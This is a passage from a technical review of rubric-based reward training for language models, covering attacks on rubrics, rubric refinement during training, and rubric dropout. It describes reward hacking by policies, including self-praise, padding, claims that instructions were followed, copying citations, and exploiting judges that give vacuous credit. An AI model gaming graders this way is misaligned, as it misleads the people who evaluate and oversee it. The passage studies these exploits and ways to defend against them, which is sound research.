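One question requires a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents report no prevention trials, so they don't support any figure. The generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials means no effect. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents give no basis for an estimate, scored 36.

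On 150 of the questions, attacks exploited between 8 and 26 per cent of rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. On 45 questions chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36 to 98 per cent. Qin and colleagues also tried a generic rubric that rewards decisive, well-cited answers and penalises hedging. Attacks exploited it on 64 per cent of the 45 questions, and exploited the rubrics written by seven of the 11 models more often than that. A likely reason is that an attacker can see from a specific criterion, such as "state the threshold", exactly which unsupported claim to make.

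None of 45 attempts to exploit rubrics based on the certificates succeeded. This shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these questions, but the test is partly circular because the same certificates determine what counts as a violation. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced exploitation from 67 to 49 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. The reductions for two stronger models were smaller and could be due to chance.

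The absolute exploitation rates depend heavily on which model checks the certificate. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the checker, the rate was 33.3 per cent with Opus, 75.6 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison between rubric writers is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

A rubric that fails under attack may still work in ordinary use. For 18 of the hard questions, Qin and colleagues had a model answer five times without seeing the rubric, and kept the answer that scored highest on the rubric. In 13 cases at least one of the five answers was honest, and in all 13 the highest-scoring answer was honest. Choosing among five answers is very weak optimisation, though, and they did not train a policy. They also tested rubrics as first written, so their results do not show whether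 a loop like RubricArmor would fix the failures.

### From accuracy and simulated attacks to a real policy

RubricArmor's main result is an accuracy score, but a rubric can become harder to cheat without becoming more accurate. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and resistance to cheating for rubrics meant to apply to many prompts. Its attacker wrote responses intended to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and a separate model checked which high-scoring responses did violate that purpose.

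| Rubric | Accuracy on preferences | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Repaired against attacks | 64.9% | 36.0% |
| Criteria selected to match preferences | 68.6% | 43.2% |

Repairing rubrics against attacks made them harder to cheat but left their accuracy unchanged. Selecting criteria by preference raised accuracy by 3.6 points but reduced successful attacks by only 3.2 points, less than a third of the reduction from repair. RubricArmor's 7-point gain in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much harder its rubrics are to cheat.

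Benchmark accuracy also may not predict how well a reward model works in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy can mislead when the benchmark pairs differ from the responses a policy writes during training. In one group of eight reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the model with the lowest accuracy on both RewardBench and RM-Bench produced the best result after PPO, although all eight results were within 1.2 points of each other. Yang and colleagues drew five of their nine test sets from RewardBench and RM-Bench.

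Simulated attacks may also miss the exploits a policy would find in training. RubricArmor's attacker is a capable model looking for a response that gets full marks by cheating, while a policy drifts towards exploiting whichever rubric flaws its own responses already hit often. Padding that raises its score from 0.4 to 0.5 is enough to be rewarded, even if it never comes near full marks. *SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to real exploitation by training a policy on the current rubrics and using its responses to look for missing criteria, but this requires a training run for every round of attacks.

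Dai and colleagues recorded what their policies exploited in 12,147 cases where the policy's highest-scoring answer lost to a lower-scoring one when a judge compared them without the rubric. In a third of these cases, the high-scoring answer contained wrong or unsafe material that no criterion penalised. Ambiguous wording accounted for 29 per cent, and in 14 per cent the rubric was wrong or too narrow, so correct answers lost marks.

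An attack loop can find missing penalties and loose wording. It is less likely to find a factual error in the rubric when one model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, as in RubricArmor, because the model may make the same error in every role. Finding a missing penalty also doesn't guarantee that the repair will add one. Missing penalties were the most common fault in Dai and colleagues' data, but about four-fifths of the criteria their repairs added rewarded responses for including something.

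## Training experiments: refining rubrics while the model trains

An attacker or a leading model can expose many faults in a rubric before training starts, but others show up only in the responses the policy learns to write. Several groups have therefore revised their rubrics between training runs, or repeatedly during a run.

### How a fixed rubric goes stale

A static rubric can be exploited, so that scores keep rising while quality falls, or become saturated, so that nearly all responses to a prompt get the same score and GRPO learns nothing from them. *CARE* (2026) traces exploitation to either a loophole in an existing criterion or the lack of a criterion for a behaviour that emerged during training. It argues for updating the rubric during training, much as developers update a reward model with fresh human labels.

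Saturation can lead to exploitation. Suppose 16 responses all deserve full marks, but the judge wrongly fails one of them on a minor criterion. Under GRPO, that response gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. When a rubric has almost stopped separating responses, most of the remaining differences in score may be such errors. If they consistently favour a certain phrase, training will make that phrase more common.

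To fix saturation, a new criterion has to separate the current responses, and almost any criterion that half of them meet will do that, even "uses the word 'however'". But to fix exploitation, the criterion has to lower the scores of the bad responses in particular. A method that rewards criteria only for separating responses can therefore fix saturation while making exploitation worse.

Writing new rubrics does not always prevent saturation either. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, 2026) trained one model both to answer prompts and to write rubrics, switching between the tasks on a fixed schedule. On 100 test prompts, the share of groups in which every response got exactly the same reward stayed between 27 and 32 per cent up to step 800, then reached 44 per cent at step 1,000.

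### Revising the rubric between runs

The simplest approach is to inspect the policy's responses after a run, write criteria against any cheating, and train again. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, did this with a 30-billion-parameter model and more than 10,000 rubrics. They found that the policy had learned to praise its own answers. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of the line "The following advice is the most relevant", which can lead a judge to rate the advice as relevant. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues then added criteria that penalise self-praise. Their final model gained 5.2 points on open-ended benchmarks, but that gain comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the new criteria contributed.

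In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) met the same problem when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed". The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean response without oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete response whose last sentence is not cut off.

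They write that these two criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a comparison of example responses. Without the criteria, the policy tended to produce self-praise or overlong answers, but they don't report how often it did so with or without them. They had also trained their judge on experts' marks, which they say made it harder to fool.

Ryu and colleagues' two general criteria did little against padding in medical answers. If similar criteria worked here, a likely reason is that He and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only if a response met every criterion, and 0 otherwise. One line of self-praise therefore reduced the reward to 0. If the reward had been an average over ten equally weighted criteria, that line would have lowered it by only a tenth.

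Revising a rubric between runs works only if the first run lasts long enough to produce the exploit and someone notices it. When Wang and colleagues planted a bias towards self-praise in a judge, the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) automated the revision with Meta Policy Optimization, in which a second language model monitors training and keeps adjusting the judge's instructions.

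### Adding criteria at every step

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, starts from a human-written rubric and looks for missing criteria each time a prompt comes up:

1. The current policy writes eight responses, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in eight pairs, each with one response from the policy and one from the control. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria.
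3. A further call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini marks the policy's responses on the human criteria and the new ones together.
5. GRPO updates the policy.

The instructions to o3-mini require every new criterion to be based on something in one of the two responses, and ask for criteria that distinguish helpful responses from ones that game the system. All new weights are positive, so a criterion about a fault has to be worded as avoiding that fault. The published algorithm uses the new criteria for only one step. When the same prompt comes up again, extraction starts from the human rubric, which keeps the rubric short but means o3-mini has to find any useful criteria again.

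In one example from Rezaei and colleagues, the prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. One response adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds that the white solid is slightly soluble in acidic conditions. Both score 9/9, but Rezaei and colleagues regard the first addition as a useful point that the rubric overlooks and the second as unnecessary.

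Suppose o3-mini agreed and added a 3-point criterion for saying that the test is specific. The scores would become 12/12 and 9/12, and GRPO would favour the first response. The criterion would reflect a real difference between the responses, but it would reward the wrong one. The first response's extra claim is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

### What a missing criterion does to an update

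Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and that the rubric contains only some of them. The gradient is the change to the policy's weights that raises the expected reward fastest. Their Proposition 1 says that

size of (true gradient − rubric's gradient) ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] × W

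where W is the sum of the missing criteria's weights, ignoring signs, and ∇ log π describes how the log-probability of a response changes with the policy's weights. If the missing criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, then W is 10, and adding the 5-point criterion halves the bound.

The two gradients differ only by the effect of the missing part of the reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this effect to the square-root term multiplied by the standard deviation of the missing part, which cannot exceed W because each mark is 0 or 1. Replacing the standard deviation with W can loosen the bound, because a missing criterion that every response meets, or that none does, has no effect on the gradient but still counts in full towards W.

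A smaller bound also doesn't guarantee a better gradient. Suppose the rubric lacks two criteria, +3 for an extra fact and −3 for padding, and the policy's current responses always contain both or neither. The two effects cancel, so the rubric's gradient is exactly right, although W is 6. Adding only the positive criterion cuts W to 3 but makes the gradient wrong, because the policy now gains 3 points for every padded answer. Such one-sided additions seem to be a real danger, since Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics put about 90 per cent of their weight on things a response should include.

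The proposition also assumes that each added criterion belongs to the true reward and has the right weight, and that the judge marks it correctly. A false criterion, like the one about limewater, introduces an error that W does not include. Rezaei and colleagues present the method as a step towards tightening the bound and don't claim it recovers every true criterion.

### Results against fixed criteria

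They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday prompts and on science problems. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard for the first set, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, for the second:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Overall judge score | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% | 34.5% |
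| Human rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| + fixed universal criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| + criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| + pairs with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 37.6% |
| + pairs with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

OnlineRubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 points over the static human rubric. After correction for length, the gain was 2.4 to 3.5 points, so longer answers account for much of the improvement. The static rubric itself added 16.4 points to the raw win rate but nothing to the corrected one.

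Viswanathan and colleagues added universal criteria to every checklist to keep responses direct and on topic. These criteria lowered the raw AlpacaEval win rate but raised the length-controlled rate to 30.3 per cent, almost as high as that of the OnlineRubrics run, which had a raw win rate of 55.0 per cent. A developer who cares mainly about padding could therefore get much of the benefit by adding these fixed criteria, without generating new ones during training. OnlineRubrics did better than the universal criteria on Arena-Hard. On GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, it beat the static rubric by about four questions.

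Extracting criteria from single responses was much less effective on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard than extracting them from pairs. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that comparing pairs helps the model identify what makes one response better. But each pair included a response from the current policy, while the single responses came from the starting model, so the fresh response could also explain the difference. They also did not test a fixed set of criteria extracted from pairs before training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of continual updates.

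Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) got much worse results when they ran OnlineRubrics for comparison in *EvoRubrics*. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with OnlineRubrics scored 8.0 per cent of the available points on the hard part of HealthBench, against 27.8 per cent with the doctors' original rubrics kept fixed. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the two methods were almost level, at 37.7 and 38.3 per cent. They ran each experiment once and may not have tuned OnlineRubrics carefully, but the 4-billion-parameter result suggests that the method can fail badly in another setup.

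### Criteria drawn from observed cheating

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. A rubric that a model writes from memory might miss relevant facts, so they first ran a web search for each prompt and had GPT-4.1 write criteria from the results. These initial criteria stayed in the rubric throughout training.

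At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads the policy's responses to a prompt, including the search results they draw on, and writes new positive and negative criteria. The positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that the rubric does not yet cover. The negative criteria penalise faults it finds, including signs of reward hacking. For example, a negative criterion can penalise a policy for copying retrieved text word for word to make its citations look more accurate.

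To limit the rubric's size, Shao and colleagues discard any added criterion on which every response gets the same mark. They rank the rest by the standard deviation of their marks and keep only the top few. This removes saturated criteria but, like Shen and colleagues' splitting rule, it can also remove a safeguard that is working. Once no response copies, the rule deletes the criterion against copying, and GPT-4.1 has to detect copying again if it returns.

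The ranking also disadvantages criteria for rare faults. A criterion that half the responses meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that flags a single response in eight has 0.33. A new exploit will usually appear in only a few responses at first, so a criterion against it may lose its place to one about a common difference in content.

Shao and colleagues tracked average scores on three benchmarks while training with and without the evolving criteria. Scores were up to 2 points lower without them, and the gap widened as training went on, as expected if fixed criteria become less useful over time. But most of the improvement seems to have come from the initial criteria, since the whole reinforcement-learning stage raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6.

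The comparison doesn't show how much of the 2 points came from less cheating. Shao and colleagues attribute the widening gap to new knowledge that the policy finds and the criteria then reward. They also note that higher training reward did not always come with higher benchmark scores.

### Training the rubric writer

OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu use an existing model to write criteria. Ding and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, instead train the rubric writer alongside the policy. Chen and colleagues call their method RACE. A third method from 2026, *MetaRubric*, keeps an untrained writer but tests each of its revisions:

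| | EvoRubrics | RACE | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an update | Every training step | Persistent saturation | The end of a training stage |
| Who writes the criteria | A separately trained copy of the policy's base model | The policy itself, in separate phases | A prompted language model |
| What the writer sees | The prompt | The prompt | The prompt, rubric and a response |
| What the writer is rewarded for | Separation, variety, agreement with human rubrics, useful advice | Separating stored pairs of responses | Nothing, but each revision must pass a test |

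The rubric writers in EvoRubrics and RACE are never shown the policy's responses and get information about them only through their own rewards. They can therefore learn to write criteria that are useful in general, but they can't respond to a particular trick in a particular answer.

In EvoRubrics, the writer produces several rubrics for each prompt, and the policy's reward is its average score across them. The writer's reward has four equal parts. Three of them measure how widely the rubrics spread the scores of the policy's responses, whether the criteria differ in meaning, and whether a judge finds the rubric similar to one written by doctors. The fourth measures whether the policy's answers score higher on the doctors' rubric after the policy revises them using the new rubric.

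The 4-billion-parameter policy earned 36.6 per cent of the available points on the hard part of HealthBench when trained with EvoRubrics, compared with 27.8 per cent when trained on the doctors' fixed rubrics. The 8-billion-parameter policy earned 42.3 and 38.3 per cent, respectively. The smaller policy also kept more of its general ability with EvoRubrics than with fixed rubrics. On FollowBench, it satisfied every constraint on 47.8 per cent of prompts before training, 32.5 per cent after training on fixed rubrics and 53.9 per cent after training with EvoRubrics.

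Removing parts of the writer's reward lowered the smaller policy's HealthBench score to between 29.1 and 34.5 per cent. Even an untrained writer did better than the doctors' fixed rubrics, so training the writer explains only part of the 8.9-point gain. Ding and colleagues suggest that the policy learns more easily from rubrics written by its own base model. Averaging over several rubrics may also have helped, since it reduces the effect of any one bad criterion.

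### Updating only when the scores stop separating

RACE handles saturation prompt by prompt. If a group of responses gets varied scores, RACE uses it to update the policy as usual. If the scores and the responses are both nearly alike, RACE skips the group because it would be of little use for improving a rubric. If the scores are nearly equal but the responses differ, RACE treats the rubric as the problem and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for later.

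When enough groups have high, nearly equal scores for long enough, the model stops training as a policy and trains as a rubric writer on the stored pairs. It goes back to answering prompts when its rubrics stop improving. The writer's reward depends on the margin, the score of the response that the old rubric ranked higher minus the score of the other:

reward = new margin / max(|old margin|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

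Suppose the old rubric scored two responses 0.82 and 0.80, a margin of 0.02. If a new rubric scores them 0.70 and 0.60, the margin grows to 0.10 and the writer gets the maximum reward of 1. If it scores them 0.60 and 0.70, reversing their order, the writer gets −1.

This trains the writer to widen the score gap the old rubric produced, whether or not that rubric ranked the two responses correctly. If the 0.02 difference came from the judge's error, the writer loses reward for correcting it. If the two responses tied exactly, a fixed rule decides which one counts as better. The design therefore remedies saturation but gives little protection against exploitation, because an answer that exploits the old rubric will tend to score higher in the pair.

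RACE reduced saturation. The share of groups with identical rewards stayed between 22 and 25 per cent late in training. The policy's average score on eight benchmarks was 73.0, compared with 71.3 for the earlier method EvoLM, which alternates on a fixed schedule, and 71.0 for fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1. Giving RACE a fixed schedule lowered its average to 71.3, and updating the policy on every group lowered it to 70.8.

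Chen and colleagues tested performance on mathematics, programming, reasoning and factual knowledge, where a program can usually check the answer. These scores are much harder to inflate with padding than rubric scores, but they provide little evidence about performance on advice or creative writing, where rubrics matter most.

### Credit for empty statements

MetaRubric starts from a judge failure it calls "vacuous credit", where the judge gives a response credit for something it does not contain. In one case, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

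To measure how common this is, the study took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to remove everything that satisfied it, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead removed general statements and left the required content, as a control, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0 per cent. Removing the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference, particularly to GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-5.5 may sometimes have left enough of it to justify credit.

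MetaRubric revises the rubric at the end of each stage of training. It shifts weight towards kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that keep minor points from outweighing essential ones. Then a language model rewrites one unclear criterion based on an actual response, for example replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The new wording replaces the old only if it brings the judge's marks closer to a reference panel's on held-out responses and a reviewer agrees that the requirement is unchanged.

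The second condition prevents the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does. It also means that MetaRubric can clarify an existing requirement but cannot add a new one to fill a rubric gap.

On PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical research abstracts, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points across three policies. It beat the best of three newer training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Freezing both the wording and the weights of the rubrics lowered the 4-billion-parameter policy's score on the hard part of HealthBench from 13.0 to 9.9, so the revisions seem to account for most of the benefit on that test.

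The study also trained a new policy from the beginning on the final rubric, which bears on whether revision has to happen during training. The new policy scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below the 10.6 that ordinary GRPO reached with the original rubric. This suggests that the final rubric was useful mainly because it fitted the earlier policy's faults at that stage of training. If the result holds, developers cannot simply reuse a rubric refined in another run. However, the study ran each configuration only once.

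### Which studies tracked quality during training

Only OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu tracked a separate measure of quality while the rubric was changing. In OnlineRubrics, Rezaei and colleagues scored the policy ten times per pass through the data, using held-out prompts with human-written rubrics. The policy trained with OnlineRubrics scored higher than the one trained with a static rubric, which is good evidence that the added criteria did not make the policy worse at meeting the human-written ones. But the held-out rubrics come from the same source as the training rubrics and may omit the same things, so a policy could score well on both while padding its answers.

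Rezaei and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare final responses. On everyday prompts, the win rate was 62.2 per cent with the human rubric and up to 68.2 per cent with OnlineRubrics. But Ryu and colleagues' results suggest that the instructions given to the judge may favour long answers.

The three benchmarks that Shao and colleagues tracked are more independent of their training rubrics, but they also grade responses against criteria. MetaRubric used a panel of three stronger judges to show that scores fell while the training reward rose, but only in runs with a static rubric. MetaRubric, EvoRubrics, RACE and AdvancedIF report final benchmark scores for their own methods.

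The most informative comparison would use judges without a rubric to score a static-rubric run past its peak in quality, and then a matching run with a changing rubric. None of these studies has done this. Their results support the claim that refining the rubric during training can produce a better final policy, but are weaker evidence that it delays over-optimisation.

### A moving target

Changing the rubric during training makes the reward hard to interpret. If a response scores 8/10 and then fails a new 3-point criterion, its score drops from 0.8 to 8/13, or 0.62, although the response is the same. GRPO can handle this because it compares responses within a group, all scored with the same rubric. But a developer can no longer tell from the reward curve whether the policy is improving, and needs a separate fixed test to decide when to stop training.

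Frequent changes may also pull the policy in different directions, for example by rewarding more detail at one step and brevity at the next. *AMARIS* (2026), another system for revising rubrics during training, warns its rubric writer in the prompt that drastic changes "can destabilize the policy" while it is learning well. This warning is a precaution, and nobody seems to have measured how large a change is safe. AMARIS also keeps some criteria permanent, lets others adapt, and records lessons from earlier revisions.

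Most of the other methods also keep something fixed. OnlineRubrics retains the human rubric, DR Tulu its initial criteria, and MetaRubric the original meaning of each requirement. EvoRubrics uses the doctors' rubrics in the writer's reward, and Ding and colleagues tested what happens without them. The 4-billion-parameter policy still earned 34.0 per cent of the points on the hard part of HealthBench, only 2.6 fewer than with the full method. On other tests it fell well below the untrained model:

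| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 47.8% |
| Fixed doctors' rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| EvoRubrics without doctors' rubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

Ding and colleagues see the HealthBench score as a sign that training the policy and writer together works even without outside supervision. In the other columns, however, the policy trained without the doctors' rubrics lost about as much performance as it did with a fixed rubric. This suggests a serious problem, which a developer who looked only at HealthBench would have missed.

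Rubric-ARM, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, trains the rubric writer and the judge together on preference labels. It updates them in turn, keeping one fixed while the other trains. The labels provide evidence from outside the pair, but the method again needs preference data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, its average policy score was 70.8, 2.2 points below RACE.

### Cost and shared blind spots

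Refinement during training adds work to every step. OnlineRubrics needs eight extra responses and eight comparisons per prompt. It also adds about eight criteria, which nearly doubles the marking for an everyday prompt that starts with ten. In EvoRubrics, the judge scores every response on every rubric, so four responses and four rubrics mean 16 gradings instead of 4, not counting the revised answers that the writer's reward requires. Ding and colleagues say they ran each experiment only once because of the computation required. RACE needs less computation, since a judge with 1.7 billion parameters gives each response a single score for the whole rubric.

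A cheaper model may still write useful criteria. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, their policy's starting model, for writing criteria and judging responses. After 1,000 steps, the average benchmark score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

But this does not show that one model can safely serve as both rubric writer and judge. If a judge accepts "guidelines differ between regions" as a question about where the patient lives, a rubric writer that interprets the sentence the same way will not correct the mistake. Ding and colleagues warn that training a policy and a rubric writer from the same base model may amplify biases the two share. Their experiments might not reveal such a bias, because they used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge in both training and evaluation.

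Using models from different companies may help, although they can also share errors. MetaRubric's acceptance test is a better safeguard than changing the writer alone, because each revision has to agree with a separate panel on responses the writer has not seen. The panel can reject a bad revision, but it cannot propose a criterion for a fault nobody has noticed.

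## Training experiments: keeping the rubric's text and changing how it is scored

Rubric refinement requires a person or model to identify a rubric's flaws. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues try to limit exploitation without identifying them. They argue that shortcuts spread because a static rubric rewards them at every step. Some criteria, such as "well-organized", also recur across many prompts, so a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn that mark on all of them. If the rewarded criteria keep changing, no single shortcut reliably earns reward.

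### Two judges during training

They trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered prompts from a benchmark with its own criteria: the hard part of HealthBench for medicine, and ResearchQA, a set of research questions, for science. GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the answers, with Claude's grade as the gold score. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token, so they used it only for these checks.

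When training used the full rubric at every step, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72 per cent. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 per cent at step 600.

A constant difference in strictness between the judges cannot explain this, because it would shift one curve up or down without changing its shape. Claude's errors could still change as the policy's style changes. Both judges also graded against the benchmark's criteria, so a fault those criteria don't cover would not lower either score.

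### Dropping criteria at random

At each step, Rubric Dropout ignores a random share of a prompt's criteria, usually 30 or 50 per cent, but always keeps at least three. Write m = 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out:

reward = Σ(m × w × g) / Σ(m × w)

The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls and developers can still track the full score.

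All responses to a prompt must be scored on the same selection of criteria. Suppose a rubric has six criteria of equal weight. Response A meets criteria 1 to 5 and response B meets only 1 to 3. If the program keeps criteria 4, 5 and 6 for A but 1, 2 and 3 for B, then A scores 2/3 and B scores 3/3, and GRPO makes the worse response more likely. With a shared selection, A scores higher than B in 16 of the 20 ways to keep three criteria and ties with B in the other 4. Sharing also gives every score in the group the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO calculates advantages.

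On average, dropout favours the same responses as the full rubric, but it adds noise, especially when a response's lead comes from one criterion. For example, two responses might each score 0.8 points above the group average, one through a single criterion and the other through sixteen criteria worth 0.05 points each. If each criterion has an independent 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both leads average 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for the first response and 0.1 for the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows broad improvement, though they present this as an intuition.

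Dropout may also help by skipping bad updates. Late in training, responses in medicine earned an average reward of about 98 per cent on rubrics with about 30 criteria, so many must have failed one criterion or none. If the responses in a group would otherwise have tied scores, a single marking error determines the whole update. With 50 per cent dropout, the misjudged criterion is absent about half the time, and the group then produces no update.

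### How much it helps

The table gives gold scores. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and field | Peak, full rubric | Peak, 50% dropped | Late, full rubric | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9% | 28.8% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
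| 4B, science | 63.2% | 63.4% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8% | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3% | 52.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Late scores were higher with dropout in every setting except the smallest policy in medicine with 50 per cent dropout. Peak scores hardly changed, so the main effect is a smaller decline afterwards. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50 per cent dropout. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training, because stopping the ordinary run at its peak would give a policy that scored 67.5 per cent, about 10 points above the late average with dropout.

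The gains in medicine are small compared with the variation between runs. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated only the 4-billion-parameter medical runs at 50 per cent dropout. The first run's late score was 26.2 per cent, as in the table, but the second's was 23.1, about the same as with the full rubric. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the 8-billion-parameter policy's 2-point gain in medicine, so that gain could be chance. The variation also makes it hard to choose a dropout rate from their other medical runs, which gave late scores of 28.7 per cent at 20 per cent dropout, 28.5 at 40 and 27.7 at 60. The 8-billion-parameter policy's gains in science, 6.4 and 7.0 points at the two rates, are much more convincing.

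Those gains were mostly in substance. At step 600, Claude marked 41.9 per cent of comparison criteria as met when training used the full rubric, and 55.9 per cent when half of it was dropped. For criteria that require an example, the figures were 59.5 and 63.4 per cent. By then, the science policy trained with the full rubric had begun to fill its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit.

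The policies continued to exploit the judge. In medicine at step 600, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 41.5 per cent of the benchmark's positive criteria with the full rubric and 37.9 per cent with 50 per cent dropout. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this rate far more by using a stronger training judge, which is more expensive.

Dropout seems to do more than slow the policy's progress towards the same over-optimised result. Yang, Guo and colleagues compared 8-billion-parameter policies at points where GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed the same share of criteria. In medicine, at 40 per cent wrongly passed, the gold score was 28.5 per cent with the full rubric and 31.3 per cent with half of it dropped. In science, at 35 per cent, the scores were 50.8 and 52.5 per cent. The difference persisted when they trained for two full passes through the data, but each comparison rests on single runs.

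They report almost no loss of training reward, but with the reward at 98 per cent, a loss would be hard to detect. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found a clearer drop when a judge marked only a random half of the criteria. The share of criteria that the trained policy met fell by an average of 2.3 points across four datasets.

### Dropping near-duplicates together

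Random dropout works poorly when several criteria reward nearly the same thing. One medical prompt is about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. Three of the rubric's 16 criteria concern the upper age limit. If the program drops 8 criteria at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the three remains and rewards much the same sentence as the others would have.

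Before training, Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria into blocks. It then drops or keeps each block as a whole, so at a rate of 50 per cent, criteria in the same block disappear together about half the time. When Yang, Guo and colleagues replayed saved marks for eight science prompts, they found that dropping half the criteria independently removed only 20 per cent of the variation in reward. They estimate that dropping half the blocks would remove about 30 per cent.

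Block Dropout raised late gold scores by a further 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 in medicine. The 2.8-point gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, comes from comparing the better of two Block Dropout runs with the worse of two ordinary dropout runs. Averaging each pair reduces it to about 0.9 points. The gains in science were similar at all three model sizes, which makes them more credible.

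### More weight for criteria that separate responses

POW3R keeps the same criteria but changes their weights during training. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that many important criteria give a policy nothing to learn from at a given moment, because all its responses meet them or none does. POW3R therefore shifts weight towards criteria on which the current responses differ. The final evaluation still uses the original weights. POW3R beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. But the measures were rubric scores and the share of responses that met every required criterion, so a policy could do well by exploiting the rubric.

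Yang, Guo and colleagues tested POW3R with their two judges on the 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine. The gold score peaked at 31.0 per cent, about the same as with the unmodified rubric. Late in training it was lower with POW3R (27.0 per cent against 28.2), and GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed more criteria (42.2 per cent against 40.4).

They suggest, plausibly, that POW3R gives the most weight to the criteria that the policy is learning to game. Suppose a trick earns one extra mark. The variance of that mark is 0.06 when one of 16 responses uses the trick, 0.25 when eight do, and zero when all do. POW3R would then give the criterion the most weight while the trick was spreading fastest.

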